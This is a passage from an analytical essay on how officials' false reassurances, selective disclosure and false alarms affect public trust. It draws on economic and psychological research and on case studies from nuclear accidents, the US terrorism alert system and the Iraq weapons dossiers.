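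Proverbs recommend the harsher response of never believing a known liar again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines that threat in repeated "cheap talk", where statements carry no direct penalty and bind nobody. If people could carry out the threat, it would keep speakers honest. However, permanent disbelief also hurts the listener, who loses a source of information, and the two sides can always agree to start afresh. A speaker who foresees this has less to fear from lying, so the listener gets less honesty than a firm threat would secure. People who need storm forecasts or drug warnings often have no other agency to turn to, so they will probably keep listening to one that has misled them.

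### What people infer from silence

Officials who want to avoid lying often leave out awkward facts. Milgrom (1981) analysed this in *Good News and Bad News* using a salesman who may keep quiet about his product but may not make false statements. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5. A salesman with a 5 will reveal it, so buyers who hear nothing can conclude that the quality is at most 4. A salesman with a 4 then does better to reveal that too, and the same reasoning applies at each step down the scale. Buyers therefore treat silence as the worst possible news, and the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything.

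Milgrom also considered a buyer who, like a typical reader of a press release, can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports his most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact reported. By this reasoning, a reader who sees three encouraging findings from an agency that holds twenty should not assume the other seventeen are equally encouraging.

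The argument assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something, a strong assumption that Milgrom states openly. Citizens often can't tell whether an agency that has published nothing about a chemical is withholding a bad result or never tested it. What silence means also depends on what people expect. If they expect an agency to announce every danger, they take its silence as good news, and the agency gains from staying silent when it should have warned them.

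Even when people know that the other side has information, they are less suspicious than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 subjects played a version of the game 45 times. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5, chose whether to reveal it, and earned more when the receiver guessed high. About 95 per cent of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most senders with a 2 did not. They were right to keep quiet, because receivers overestimated the numbers that senders withheld. Players reached the predicted result only when they swapped roles and learned the true number after every round; general information about how often senders kept quiet was not enough.

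Jin and colleagues built a game that is much simpler than public life, where people seldom learn promptly what an agency withheld. Their result suggests that selective disclosure can work for a long time. People may go on trusting the agency as omissions accumulate, until a leak or an accident reveals many of them at once and they have to reconsider all of its earlier statements.

### Noticing the persuasion

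People may become suspicious even without a disaster, simply because they recognise a sales technique. Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that consumers learn persuaders' goals and tactics over time, and use this knowledge to judge both the product and the marketer. Once someone sees an action as a tactic, its meaning changes. For instance, a shop assistant's compliment is pleasant until the customer realises that it comes just before the offer of an extended warranty.

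In the terms of the worked example, a leaked memo can raise suspicion even when nothing bad has happened. Suppose a trusting listener accepts a reassurance, which lowers their belief in the danger from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and then learns from the memo that the agency would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real. Their belief should return to 10 per cent. They need not be more afraid than they were at first, but the agency can no longer reassure them.

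Some marketing researchers predict a stronger reaction. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems apply the persuasion knowledge model to "washing", in which companies advertise virtues they lack, such as care for the environment. They argue that communication starts to have a negative effect once customers suspect it. However, most work on persuasion knowledge concerns advertising and consumer behaviour, and people can avoid a distrusted brand more easily than a distrusted weather service. The research supports the claim that people respond to a motive they notice, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly they would respond to a ministry.

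Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, describes a different reaction. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose want to take it back, sometimes by doing the opposite of what the speaker wants. Pressure triggers this reaction, so even an honest message can provoke it. A person may accept that smoking causes cancer and still light a cigarette because a poster ordered them not to. Bayes' rule doesn't explain this choice, since the smoker's beliefs are accurate.

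The two theories therefore suggest different remedies. If listeners resent a hidden motive, the agency can disclose it, and if they resent an order, the agency can explain the danger and leave the choice to them. Disclosing the motive may do little for someone who objects to being told what to do. When people ignore its advice, an agency cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether they doubt its honesty or dislike its tone.

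### The dispute over the backfire effect

Political psychologists once had evidence that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. The finding became known as the backfire effect. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) observed that the effect implied correcting fake news could be worse than useless.

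In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale, running five experiments with more than 10,100 subjects on 52 issues. They chose polarised issues, where the effect should have appeared, but no correction made beliefs worse. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people across the political spectrum usually moved at least some of the way towards the facts. Loyalty still mattered, since people were especially ready to accept a correction that embarrassed the other side. The evidence from this many issues outweighs the original result, and officials have little reason to withhold a correction for fear that it will strengthen the error.

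Such reversals are also unusual in the worked example. However strongly the public suspects that the agency always reassures, a reassurance never pushes belief in the danger above the initial 10 per cent. A reassurance raises that belief only if people think reassurances are more common when the danger is real. Suppose they suspect that the agency reassures the public about every real danger but only a tenth of harmless cases, and says nothing about the rest. If they think this 50 per cent likely, a reassurance raises belief in the danger from 10 to 12 per cent. Noor and Yang's general version of this condition is that a message backfires only if the listener's own theory of the source pushes belief in the opposite direction from the source's account of itself. Some people say they believe nothing until the government denies it, but few can hold that view about every subject.

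Wood and Porter measured whether people accepted facts. A sender can also lose credibility while its audience accepts the message, which is a different kind of backfire. When an agency that may always reassure issues another reassurance, belief in the danger falls from 10 to 6.6 per cent while suspicion of the agency rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Among people who already thought the danger 60 per cent likely, belief falls further, by 11 points, and suspicion rises by 18 points. A survey that measured only belief in the danger would make the reassurance look successful in both cases and miss the rise in suspicion.

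To detect the loss of trust, researchers therefore have to ask people about the source and watch how they respond to its next statement. People's beliefs are unlikely to match the predicted percentages exactly, because people misjudge silence, as Jin and colleagues found, and tend to update too little, which Noor and Yang describe as a notably robust experimental finding. The direction of the change is easier to test. Once a disaster has raised people's suspicion that an agency always reassures to 83 per cent, its next reassurance should lower belief in a new danger only from 10 to 8.9 per cent, while a warning should still raise it to 47 per cent. If people dismiss the warning too, they have drawn a broader conclusion than the disaster alone supports. They may think that the agency says whatever suits it or that it is incompetent, or they may be too angry to listen.

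## False reassurance: nuclear tests and nuclear accidents

Nuclear officials have several times told the public that a danger was small while their own files gave reason for doubt. Lawsuits, archives and inquiries later made many of those files public, so historians can compare what officials said with what they knew. If the worked example's arithmetic is right, a false reassurance should make people doubt the agency's next reassurance but leave its next warning believable. But most of these cases also involved a burning or melting reactor, so people may have lost trust because of the accident itself.

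### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed American nuclear weapons, exploded about 100 of them above ground in Nevada. It told people living downwind, mainly in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, that the tests would not endanger them. In a 1955 booklet, the AEC advised them not to worry about fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after an explosion.

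The AEC already had cause for concern. It set off eleven bombs in the spring of 1953, when 11,710 sheep were grazing in an area from 40 miles north to 160 miles east of the test site. That spring and summer, 4,390 of the ewes and new lambs died, according to *ContamiNATION* (2024), a report by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. Some veterinarians who examined the animals for the government suspected radiation, but in January 1954 the AEC announced that fallout had not killed the sheep. The ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge in their case concluded that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court rejected that conclusion.

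People downwind brought their own lawsuit in August 1979, after journalists and Congress had obtained many of the AEC's records. While it was pending, a federal task force concluded unanimously that fallout had probably caused a small number of illnesses or deaths and that the government should accept responsibility for them. The journalist Susan Stranaham reported that the White House disbanded the task force. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided 24 test cases out of more than 1,100. He ruled for ten claimants, finding that officials had failed to warn people properly or to measure their exposure.

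The appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987. LSU Law Center's *Atomic Fallout Cases* explains that the law that lets citizens sue the federal government protects its deliberate policy choices, and the court held that the testing programme was one. The court did not find that the AEC had told the truth. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1988 (Associated Press, 1988). In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised to the victims and provided $50,000 to people who had lived in listed counties and developed listed cancers, without requiring them to prove that fallout had caused the disease. Congress let the scheme lapse in 2024, then revived it in July 2025 with payments of $100,000 and a larger area.

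No survey tracked trust among these families before and after the disclosures, so the best evidence is their behaviour. In 2006 the Pentagon planned to explode 700 tons of conventional explosive at the Nevada site and said the dust would be harmless. Many people in Utah did not believe this and feared the blast would stir up old fallout. The Pentagon cancelled the test in February 2007. Their doubt about a new reassurance, half a century after the original ones, matches the prediction in the worked example.

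### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and scattered radioactive iodine over nearby farms. Officials warned the public about the most immediate danger and stopped the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres. Sir William Penney, who led the nuclear weapons programme, headed a committee of inquiry. It interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits and reported on 26 October, according to the introduction to the 2017 republication of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

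On 8 November the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that he wanted to give the country the "fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He published a less technical version of the report, prepared by Penney's committee. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that he had already told his Cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest, and that officials worked to recover every copy in circulation.

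Macmillan seems to have had two motives. Britain was negotiating with the United States to resume nuclear cooperation, and IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* describes his fear that the failings described in the report would harm the talks. Advisers also warned him that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry, according to *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), from the broadcasting archive Learning on Screen. The second motive makes the published version an attempt to manage public trust.

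The government released the original report in January 1988 under the rule that opened its papers after thirty years. Asked about the report's implications, the energy minister Michael Spicer replied that the records held nothing on the fire's causes or effects that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). By then, three decades of research and leaks had added to what the public knew. People knew much less in 1957, when the suppressed report could have informed the debate over whether the industry was well run.

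The Windscale case shows that cover-ups can succeed. The secret lasted thirty years, until after Macmillan's death, and there is little sign of lasting damage to trust. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) reports surveys in which 32 per cent of Britons in 2005 felt confident that the government adequately regulated nuclear power, and 41 per cent did in 2010. However, nobody asked the same question in 1987 and 1989, so a temporary fall could have gone unrecorded.

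### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, began to overheat, and about half of its core eventually melted. That morning William Scranton, the state's lieutenant governor, told reporters that there was no danger to public health, relying on information from the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison. By the afternoon he was telling them that the company had given him conflicting information.

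The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Jimmy Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to lead, found that the utility had played down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Later that week, by contrast, the federal regulator became a source of exaggerated stories. The commission did not find a systematic cover-up, because many of the officials talking to the press were themselves confused. Only the utility's first statements come close to false reassurance in the strict sense.

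Metropolitan Edison had also disclosed the reactor's earlier problems in weekly press releases, while consistently saying that the plant was safe. Local reporters did not pursue the problems and often did not understand them. People living nearby therefore had no useful warning, even though the company had published the facts.

On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Part of the difference is because families travel together, but in a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, most of those who left gave confusing information as one of their reasons. The Kemeny commission concluded that the quality of public information affects people's willingness to accept official guidance, and in this case people treated the warning as an understatement.

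### What officials held back at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down over the next few days. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of the investigations, Prime Minister Naoto Kan appointed a twelve-member inquiry under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studied accidents, and asked it to work independently of the government. Japan's parliament, the Diet, then set up its own inquiry, NAIIC (2012), which was the first independent commission in the Diet's history. Together, the two inquiries examined three things that officials had withheld or softened.

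Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, to predict where a radioactive plume would go and what doses people would receive. During the 2011 Fukushima accident, the loss of power cut off the reactor data it needed, so its operators assumed a standard rate of release. Their maps could then suggest the plume's direction but not the doses. The science ministry had results within hours and passed some to the US military on 14 March. The public saw a first map on 23 March and most of the others only in late April and May. Meanwhile, thousands of people from the town of Namie had taken shelter north-west of the plant, where the heaviest fallout came down on 15 March. In May, Goshi Hosono, an aide to Prime Minister Naoto Kan, said officials had feared a panic.

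The inquiries disagreed about how much harm withholding the maps did. Hatamura's inquiry thought that even crude maps could have helped towns choose which way to flee. NAIIC judged the forecasts too uncertain to have guided the first evacuation orders. Even if NAIIC was right, the government could have published the maps with that caveat. Instead, evacuees learned later that officials had mapped the plume and not told them.

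Sakae Muto, a vice-president of TEPCO, spoke of a possible meltdown until 14 March, when a colleague brought him a memo at a news conference and whispered that the prime minister's office had forbidden the word. This is reported in *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’*, an article on a 2016 investigation by lawyers who interviewed 70 current and former TEPCO officials. CTV News' *Japan utility delay in declaring meltdown was coverup* reports that the company spoke of "core damage" for two months, although its officials knew, and computer simulations suggested, that the fuel had melted. A TEPCO manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of a core, but the company did not admit that this definition existed until February 2016.

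In June 2016 Naomi Hirose, who had become TEPCO's president after the accident, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup." TEPCO (2016) apologised and blamed its previous leadership for the instruction not to say "meltdown". Who first gave the instruction remains in dispute. Associated Press' *Japan lawmaker denies pressuring TEPCO not to say meltdown* reports that the lawyers inferred pressure from the prime minister's office but found no direct evidence. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman in 2011, denied that he or Kan had given any such order. A later inquiry that TEPCO set up with Niigata prefecture attributed the instruction to Masataka Shimizu, the company's president at the time. Citizens therefore have to decide from conflicting official accounts whether to distrust the company, the government or both.

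Edano repeatedly told reporters that radiation levels would have "no immediate effect" on health. Listeners could take this to mean they had nothing to worry about, or that they would fall ill later. He told parliament in November 2011 that he had used the phrase seven times in 39 press conferences over the first two weeks, five of them about food and drink. He said he had meant that eating a contaminated item once or twice would do no harm, although eating it for a year might. Hatamura's inquiry criticised the ambiguity.

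United Nations scientists have since documented no harm to residents' health that they could attribute directly to radiation, which supports the milder reading. The phrase is better described as selective disclosure than false reassurance, since Edano did not say what would happen to people who stayed. In April 2011 the government set a limit of 20 millisieverts a year for schools in Fukushima, compared with the usual 1 millisievert for the public, and one of its radiation advisers, Toshiso Kosako, resigned in protest. The confusion has lasted, and the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) still lists the difference between regulatory limits and reference values among the unresolved problems, along with food safety and the water stored at the plant.

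NAIIC's harshest findings concerned the years before 2011. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reported that NAIIC called the accident "clearly 'man-made'" and said TEPCO and the regulators had deliberately postponed safety decisions or made ones that suited them. NAIIC also rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami. Its survey of evacuees found that only about a fifth of residents in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the government ordered people within three kilometres to leave.

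### Japanese trust before and after

Japanese people had little faith in nuclear regulation even before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Poortinga and colleagues reported that 19 per cent agreed in January 2007 that current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power, falling to 9 per cent in July 2011. They attribute the low starting point partly to earlier accidents, including one at a uranium plant in Tokaimura that killed two workers.

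The share of people who trusted local governments as a source of information about a disaster also fell, from 32.5 per cent before the accident to 21.3 per cent three months later and 16.1 per cent after a year, according to figures that ERIA, an economic research institute for Asian governments, took from a 2013 presentation by the researcher Hirotada Hirose. Local governments had not run the reactors or coined the phrase "core damage", so distrust of those who had seems to have spread to them.

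The longest series comes from JAERO's *原子力に関する世論調査*, a nearly annual opinion survey by a foundation that promotes public knowledge of nuclear energy. Interviewers show about 1,200 people a list of words and ask them to tick any they associate with nuclear power.

| Survey | "Cannot be trusted" | "Can be trusted" | "Necessary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 15.4% | 1.4% | 31.7% |
| September 2010 | 10.2% | 1.8% | 35.4% |
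| November 2011 | 24.3% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| December 2013 | 25.4% | 0.3% | 14.8% |
| October 2015 | 30.0% | 1.1% | 23.2% |
| October 2016 | 26.8% | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| October 2017 | 30.2% | 0.8% | 17.9% |
| October 2020 | 18.8% | 1.2% | 23.4% |
| October 2023 | 11.1% | 1.4% | 28.1% |
| October 2024 | 13.5% | 1.3% | 26.8% |

Distrust more than doubled after the accident, stayed high for six years and then fell almost to its old level. Few people trusted nuclear power at any point. The recovery therefore consists of people who stopped thinking of it as untrustworthy, few of whom have come to trust it. In 2024, 25.5 per cent of the people who knew most about nuclear power chose "cannot be trusted", compared with 7.3 per cent of those who knew nothing about it. The most knowledgeable were also more likely to choose "can be trusted", by 7.8 to 0.4 per cent, so knowledge seems to have given people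 opinions of both kinds.

Other recent figures also suggest uncertainty more than hostility. In the 2024 survey (JAERO, 2025), 58.1 per cent accepted nuclear power at least for the time being, only 4.9 per cent wanted to abolish it at once, and a record 33.1 per cent did not know. The most common reason for not knowing, chosen by a third of this group (about 11 per cent of the whole sample), was that they could not tell which information to believe. In December 2025, 44.7 per cent of people supported restarting reactors and 26.1 per cent opposed it, according to Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025).

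TEPCO restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in February 2026, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026). But the commission, which advises the government, says in the full white paper that public distrust remains deeply rooted fifteen years after the Fukushima accident, partly because the government and TEPCO gave poor information during it. The industry gave the public another reason for distrust in January 2026, when Chubu Electric Power, Japan's third-largest utility, disclosed that it might have manipulated earthquake data for two reactors. In September its president said that he and the chairperson would resign and that the company would withdraw its applications to restart the reactors, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

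### The accident or the messaging

Japanese opinion did not turn against nuclear power immediately after the accident. *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* reports that in April 2011, with the reactors still out of control, 51 per cent of people wanted to keep nuclear power at its current level, 30 per cent wanted less of it and 11 per cent wanted none. Four to six months after the accident, about 70 per cent wanted to reduce or abolish it, according to Kitada's (2013) study of thirty years of polling, *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power Generation Measured in Continuous Polls*. In between, the press reported extensively on malpractice in the industry, which suggests that people were reacting to what they learned about its conduct rather than to the accident alone.

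The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that people turned against nuclear power because they came to understand how bad the accident was. TEPCO was still talking about "core damage" in April and did not confirm a meltdown until May. Over the summer, people learned that radioactive caesium had been found in beef and saw that evacuees still could not go home. If this explanation is right, misleading messages delayed the loss of support but did not cause it.

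Britain offers a rough comparison, since people there watched the same accident on television. Support for building more nuclear power stations rose from 17 per cent in 2010 to 23 per cent in August 2011, and the share of Britons who thought the risks outweighed the benefits fell from 36 to 28 per cent. Poortinga and colleagues caution that only the 2011 survey was done online, which may have increased "don't know" answers. They suggest that some people thought such an accident unlikely in Britain. A distant meltdown need not damage trust in a country's own regulators. But the British had neither lost their homes nor heard their own officials mislead them, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

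TEPCO's admission in June 2016 is closer to a clean test of how deception affects trust, because it revealed a deception without any new accident. If the deception itself mattered a great deal, distrust should have risen. In JAERO's surveys it instead fell from 30.0 per cent in October 2015 to 26.8 per cent in October 2016, then returned to 30.2 per cent a year later. These changes are small, since a random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Most people who were going to distrust TEPCO had probably done so already, so the result is limited evidence about a company with a cleaner record.

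According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, JAERO thinks that opinion throughout the series follows the volume of news about the accident and about restarting reactors. Both bodies have an interest in an explanation that requires no change in the industry's behaviour, but it does fit the decline in distrust after 2017. It fits October 2023 less well. Distrust was then at its lowest level since the accident, although TEPCO had begun releasing treated water from the plant into the sea two months earlier, amid heavy coverage. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were checking those releases, and several Japanese agencies were publishing their own measurements, so people did not have to rely on TEPCO's word.

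The evidence suggests that the accident and the regulatory failures behind it explain most of the fall in support for nuclear power. If NAIIC was right, people who stopped trusting the rules had good reason to, and more candid messaging would not have fixed the inadequate sea wall. Messaging probably explains more of the narrower loss of trust, in which people no longer knew whose information to accept.

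### France, Finland and Sweden

France shows that support for nuclear power can survive bad government messaging. On 6 May 1986, ten days after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, the agriculture ministry announced that France was far enough away to have escaped the fallout entirely. The cloud had crossed the country, leaving most of its caesium in the east and in Corsica. Within a week the newspaper *Libération* accused officials of a radioactive lie, and the cloud that "stopped at the border" became a national joke. Pierre Pellerin, who ran the radiation protection service, had acknowledged a rise in radioactivity but called it harmless. A long criminal investigation of him ended in 2012 without a trial.

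France kept opening reactors and came to generate about three quarters of its electricity from them. Public opinion of nuclear power became more critical after 1986 but never collapsed as it did in Japan. A government can keep building without much public consent, so the number of reactors is weak evidence of trust. Surveys by the French radiation safety institute have regularly found that most people doubt they are told the truth about Chernobyl's fallout in France. Many French people evidently disbelieve officials about the fallout but still want the electricity. The misleading statement damaged the state's credibility, but without an accident on French soil, that loss did little harm to nuclear power.

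Finland and Sweden both gave municipalities a veto over hosting a permanent underground store for spent nuclear fuel. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, in Finland, voted 20 to 7 to accept one. In Sweden, voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further investigation in referendums in 1995 and 1997. The waste company left both and concentrated on places willing to take part, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

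The Swedish process also continued after some corrosion scientists argued that the copper canisters might fail much sooner than the company claimed. In January 2018 an environmental court advised the government that the company had not resolved these doubts. Östhammar's council had heard both sides when it voted in favour of the store in October 2020, and the government approved it in 2022. Local people had some reason to believe the safety case because they could have refused the store and had seen a court take the critics seriously.

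The Finnish and Swedish cases do not prove that openness produces consent. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, with the jobs and tax revenue they bring, and Swedish planners settled on Östhammar partly because less willing places had dropped out. High trust in government may also have preceded the open process and made it easier to run. The Swedish case does show that people will not inevitably reject a nuclear project once officials let them hear serious doubts about it.

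### Did people stop believing warnings?

Most of the surveys cover whether people think nuclear power is safe, well regulated or worth having, so they measure belief in reassurance. People's behaviour is better evidence of how they respond to warnings. At Three Mile Island far more people left than the governor had advised to leave. In September 2011 the Japanese government counted about 50,000 people who had left homes in Fukushima prefecture outside the official evacuation zones. These families took the danger more seriously than the authorities, who said they could safely stay.

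The worked example predicts this pattern for a source that people suspect of always reassuring. Disbelief in reassurance can itself do harm. Poortinga and colleagues note that frail elderly patients died as a direct result of the Fukushima evacuation. A government will find it harder to prevent unnecessary flight if people no longer believe it when it says they can stay.

The fall in trust in local governments is the main evidence to the contrary. Japanese towns issue tsunami warnings and evacuation orders as well as reassurances, and Hirose's question was about disasters in general. People who no longer consider their local government a reliable source may hesitate the next time it tells them to evacuate. But Hirose did not ask whether they would, and a person can distrust what local officials say about radiation and still head for high ground after a tsunami warning.

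## False alarms: terrorism alerts, Iraq and storm warnings

Nuclear officials lost public trust mostly by playing down dangers. A government can also lose trust by raising the alarm too readily, which gives people reason to discount its later warnings. Between 2002 and 2011 the US government raised and lowered a public terrorism alert, but the public never saw the attacks the government feared. In the same period the American and British governments warned of Iraqi weapons that nobody found. The best measurements of how false alarms affect trust come from tornado forecasting, because forecasters issue far more warnings.

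### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, White House homeland security director Tom Ridge announced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: green (low risk), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials had issued a series of general warnings in the autumn of 2001, and Ridge offered the standard scale as the remedy for complaints that those warnings were too vague.

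The federal government cannot order states, cities or companies to guard against terrorism, so an alert works only if it persuades them that protection is worth the cost. In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen describe how the designers expected this to happen. The White House would set the five levels, and agencies and local officials would spend a year writing down what they would do at each. The White House could then choose the level that triggered the actions it wanted. But agencies and local officials had more pressing work and never wrote the plans. The president's directive also didn't say what evidence justified each colour, although a federal plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its alert levels.

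Under an orange alert, people learned that the risk was high but not what to do about it. The notice for the alert of May 2003 listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. When the level rose again over the winter holidays, officials advised the public to travel as planned. Kenneth Allen, who ran a group that campaigned for better public warnings, asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was serious. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier (2009) argued that spreading dread without giving people anything to do helped the terrorists, who want people to live in fear.

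In polls from this period, 73 per cent of Americans could name the current alert level and 57 per cent thought the system provided useful information. Only 9 per cent had changed their daily routines, though it is unclear what the others should have done. Local officials lost interest too. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not during later ones.

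Shapiro and Cohen use Bayes' rule to explain why vague alerts fail even when people trust them. Suppose an alert persuades everyone that there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack somewhere. If it covers 1,000 equally likely targets, each target's manager should estimate a 0.01 per cent chance of being hit, which would hardly justify hiring a guard. If it covers five, the figure is 2 per cent. The Transparency Policy Project notes that in August 2004 the government named particular buildings, including the Prudential building in Newark and the headquarters of the World Bank. However, officials soon admitted that much of the surveillance behind that warning dated from 2000 and 2001.

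### Suspicion of politics

In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the administration lowered the terrorism alert level from orange to yellow, although the threat had not changed. An official told reporters that this left room to raise it when the war began without going to red, which might cause "a real panic". Anyone who read this explanation learned that officials set the colour partly for its effect on the public.

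The August 2004 alert came three months before a presidential election. Howard Dean, who had sought the Democratic nomination, said on television that he could not tell how much of it was real and how much was politics. In a poll that week, 40 per cent of the public thought that politics at least partly explained increases in the alert level. There were some grounds for this suspicion. The sociologist Robb Willer found that President George W. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 points after major terrorism warnings, which gave officials a motive to exaggerate. But genuine warnings could have the same effect, so Willer's result does not show that officials exaggerated.

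Ridge was the first secretary of homeland security, from 2003 to 2005. In May 2005 he said that some colleagues had been "really aggressive" about raising the alert level and that his department had replied, "For that?" In his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, he described a meeting on the weekend before the 2004 election, just after Osama bin Laden had released a new video. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to raise the level. Ridge opposed them, and the level stayed the same. He wrote that he had wondered whether the argument was about security or politics. After the book drew publicity, he told interviewers that he had not meant to accuse his colleagues of playing politics, and Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, denied that politics had played a part. Voters, who had not been at the meeting, had even less basis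 than Ridge for judging the officials' motives.

The system could not recover because nobody outside the government could tell a justified alert from an unjustified one. By mid-2007 officials had raised the level to orange eight times, and none of those alerts ended with the break-up of a terrorist cell. In July 2005, after bombings in London, they raised the level for public transport while saying they had no specific, credible information about an attack in America. Under the department's own rules, that should have ruled out an increase. A month later they lowered it, citing the lack of specific threats.

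In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, the new secretary, asked a panel led by Townsend and the former FBI director William Webster to review the system. The panel found indifference at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to extracts published by Security Debrief. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (cubgovpubs, 2009) says the members disagreed about keeping the colours but recommended three levels instead of five. Napolitano dropped the colours in 2011. The department promised that when a credible threat developed, "we will tell you" and give whatever information could help people stay safe, according to the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*. But Rick Nelson, a security analyst, told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that saying too much could tip off a terrorist cell that someone had infiltrated it. *The Problem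 of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that the replacement system issued no alerts in its first four years.

### Iraq's missing weapons

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. Tony Blair, the prime minister, wrote in its foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and he told parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Six months earlier the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had called it "sporadic and patchy". The dossier also said that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original report seems to have been about short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier omitted this, and some newspapers reported that British bases in Cyprus were in range.

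After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. A review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted the intelligence. It concluded that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of what the evidence supported. It also found that the dossier had left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about how thin that evidence was, so readers would have thought the intelligence fuller and firmer than it was.

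The US Senate's intelligence committee reached a similar conclusion in the same month. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had written a classified estimate for Congress and a shorter white paper for the public. In the classified version, the agencies acknowledged that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile before estimating its size. The white paper included an estimate without that caveat. The Energy Department's enrichment experts doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium, but the white paper mentioned only that some specialists disagreed, without identifying them. The senators concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. They also found that most of the main judgements in the classified estimate were overstated or unsupported, so restoring the caveats would have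 made the public case more honest but not correct.

Most analysts and ministers believed that Iraq had some such weapons, so many of the individual claims were errors rather than lies. The certainty is harder to explain as error, because the people who wrote the public versions had the caveats in front of them. When the Pew Research Center asked in March 2004 whether American and British leaders had been misinformed about the weapons or had lied, 31 per cent of Americans said they had lied, compared with 41 per cent of Britons, 69 per cent of Germans and 82 per cent of French people. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the Bush administration had deliberately misled them rose from 31 per cent in mid-2003 to 50 per cent in April 2005. The war was going badly by then, so it is unclear from the polls how much of the anger was about the claims and how much was about the casualties.

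A later British warning gives better evidence of spillover. In August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The Joint Intelligence Committee published its judgement that the Syrian government was very probably responsible, and David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, asked parliament to support military action in principle. In the debate, Cameron conceded that the Iraq episode had poisoned "the well of public opinion". Parliament voted against him by 285 to 272. Some members accepted the intelligence but opposed the attack for other reasons. Still, Cameron had to contend with distrust left by the 2002 dossier, though he had not written it and belonged to a different party from Blair.

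### Measuring the cry-wolf effect

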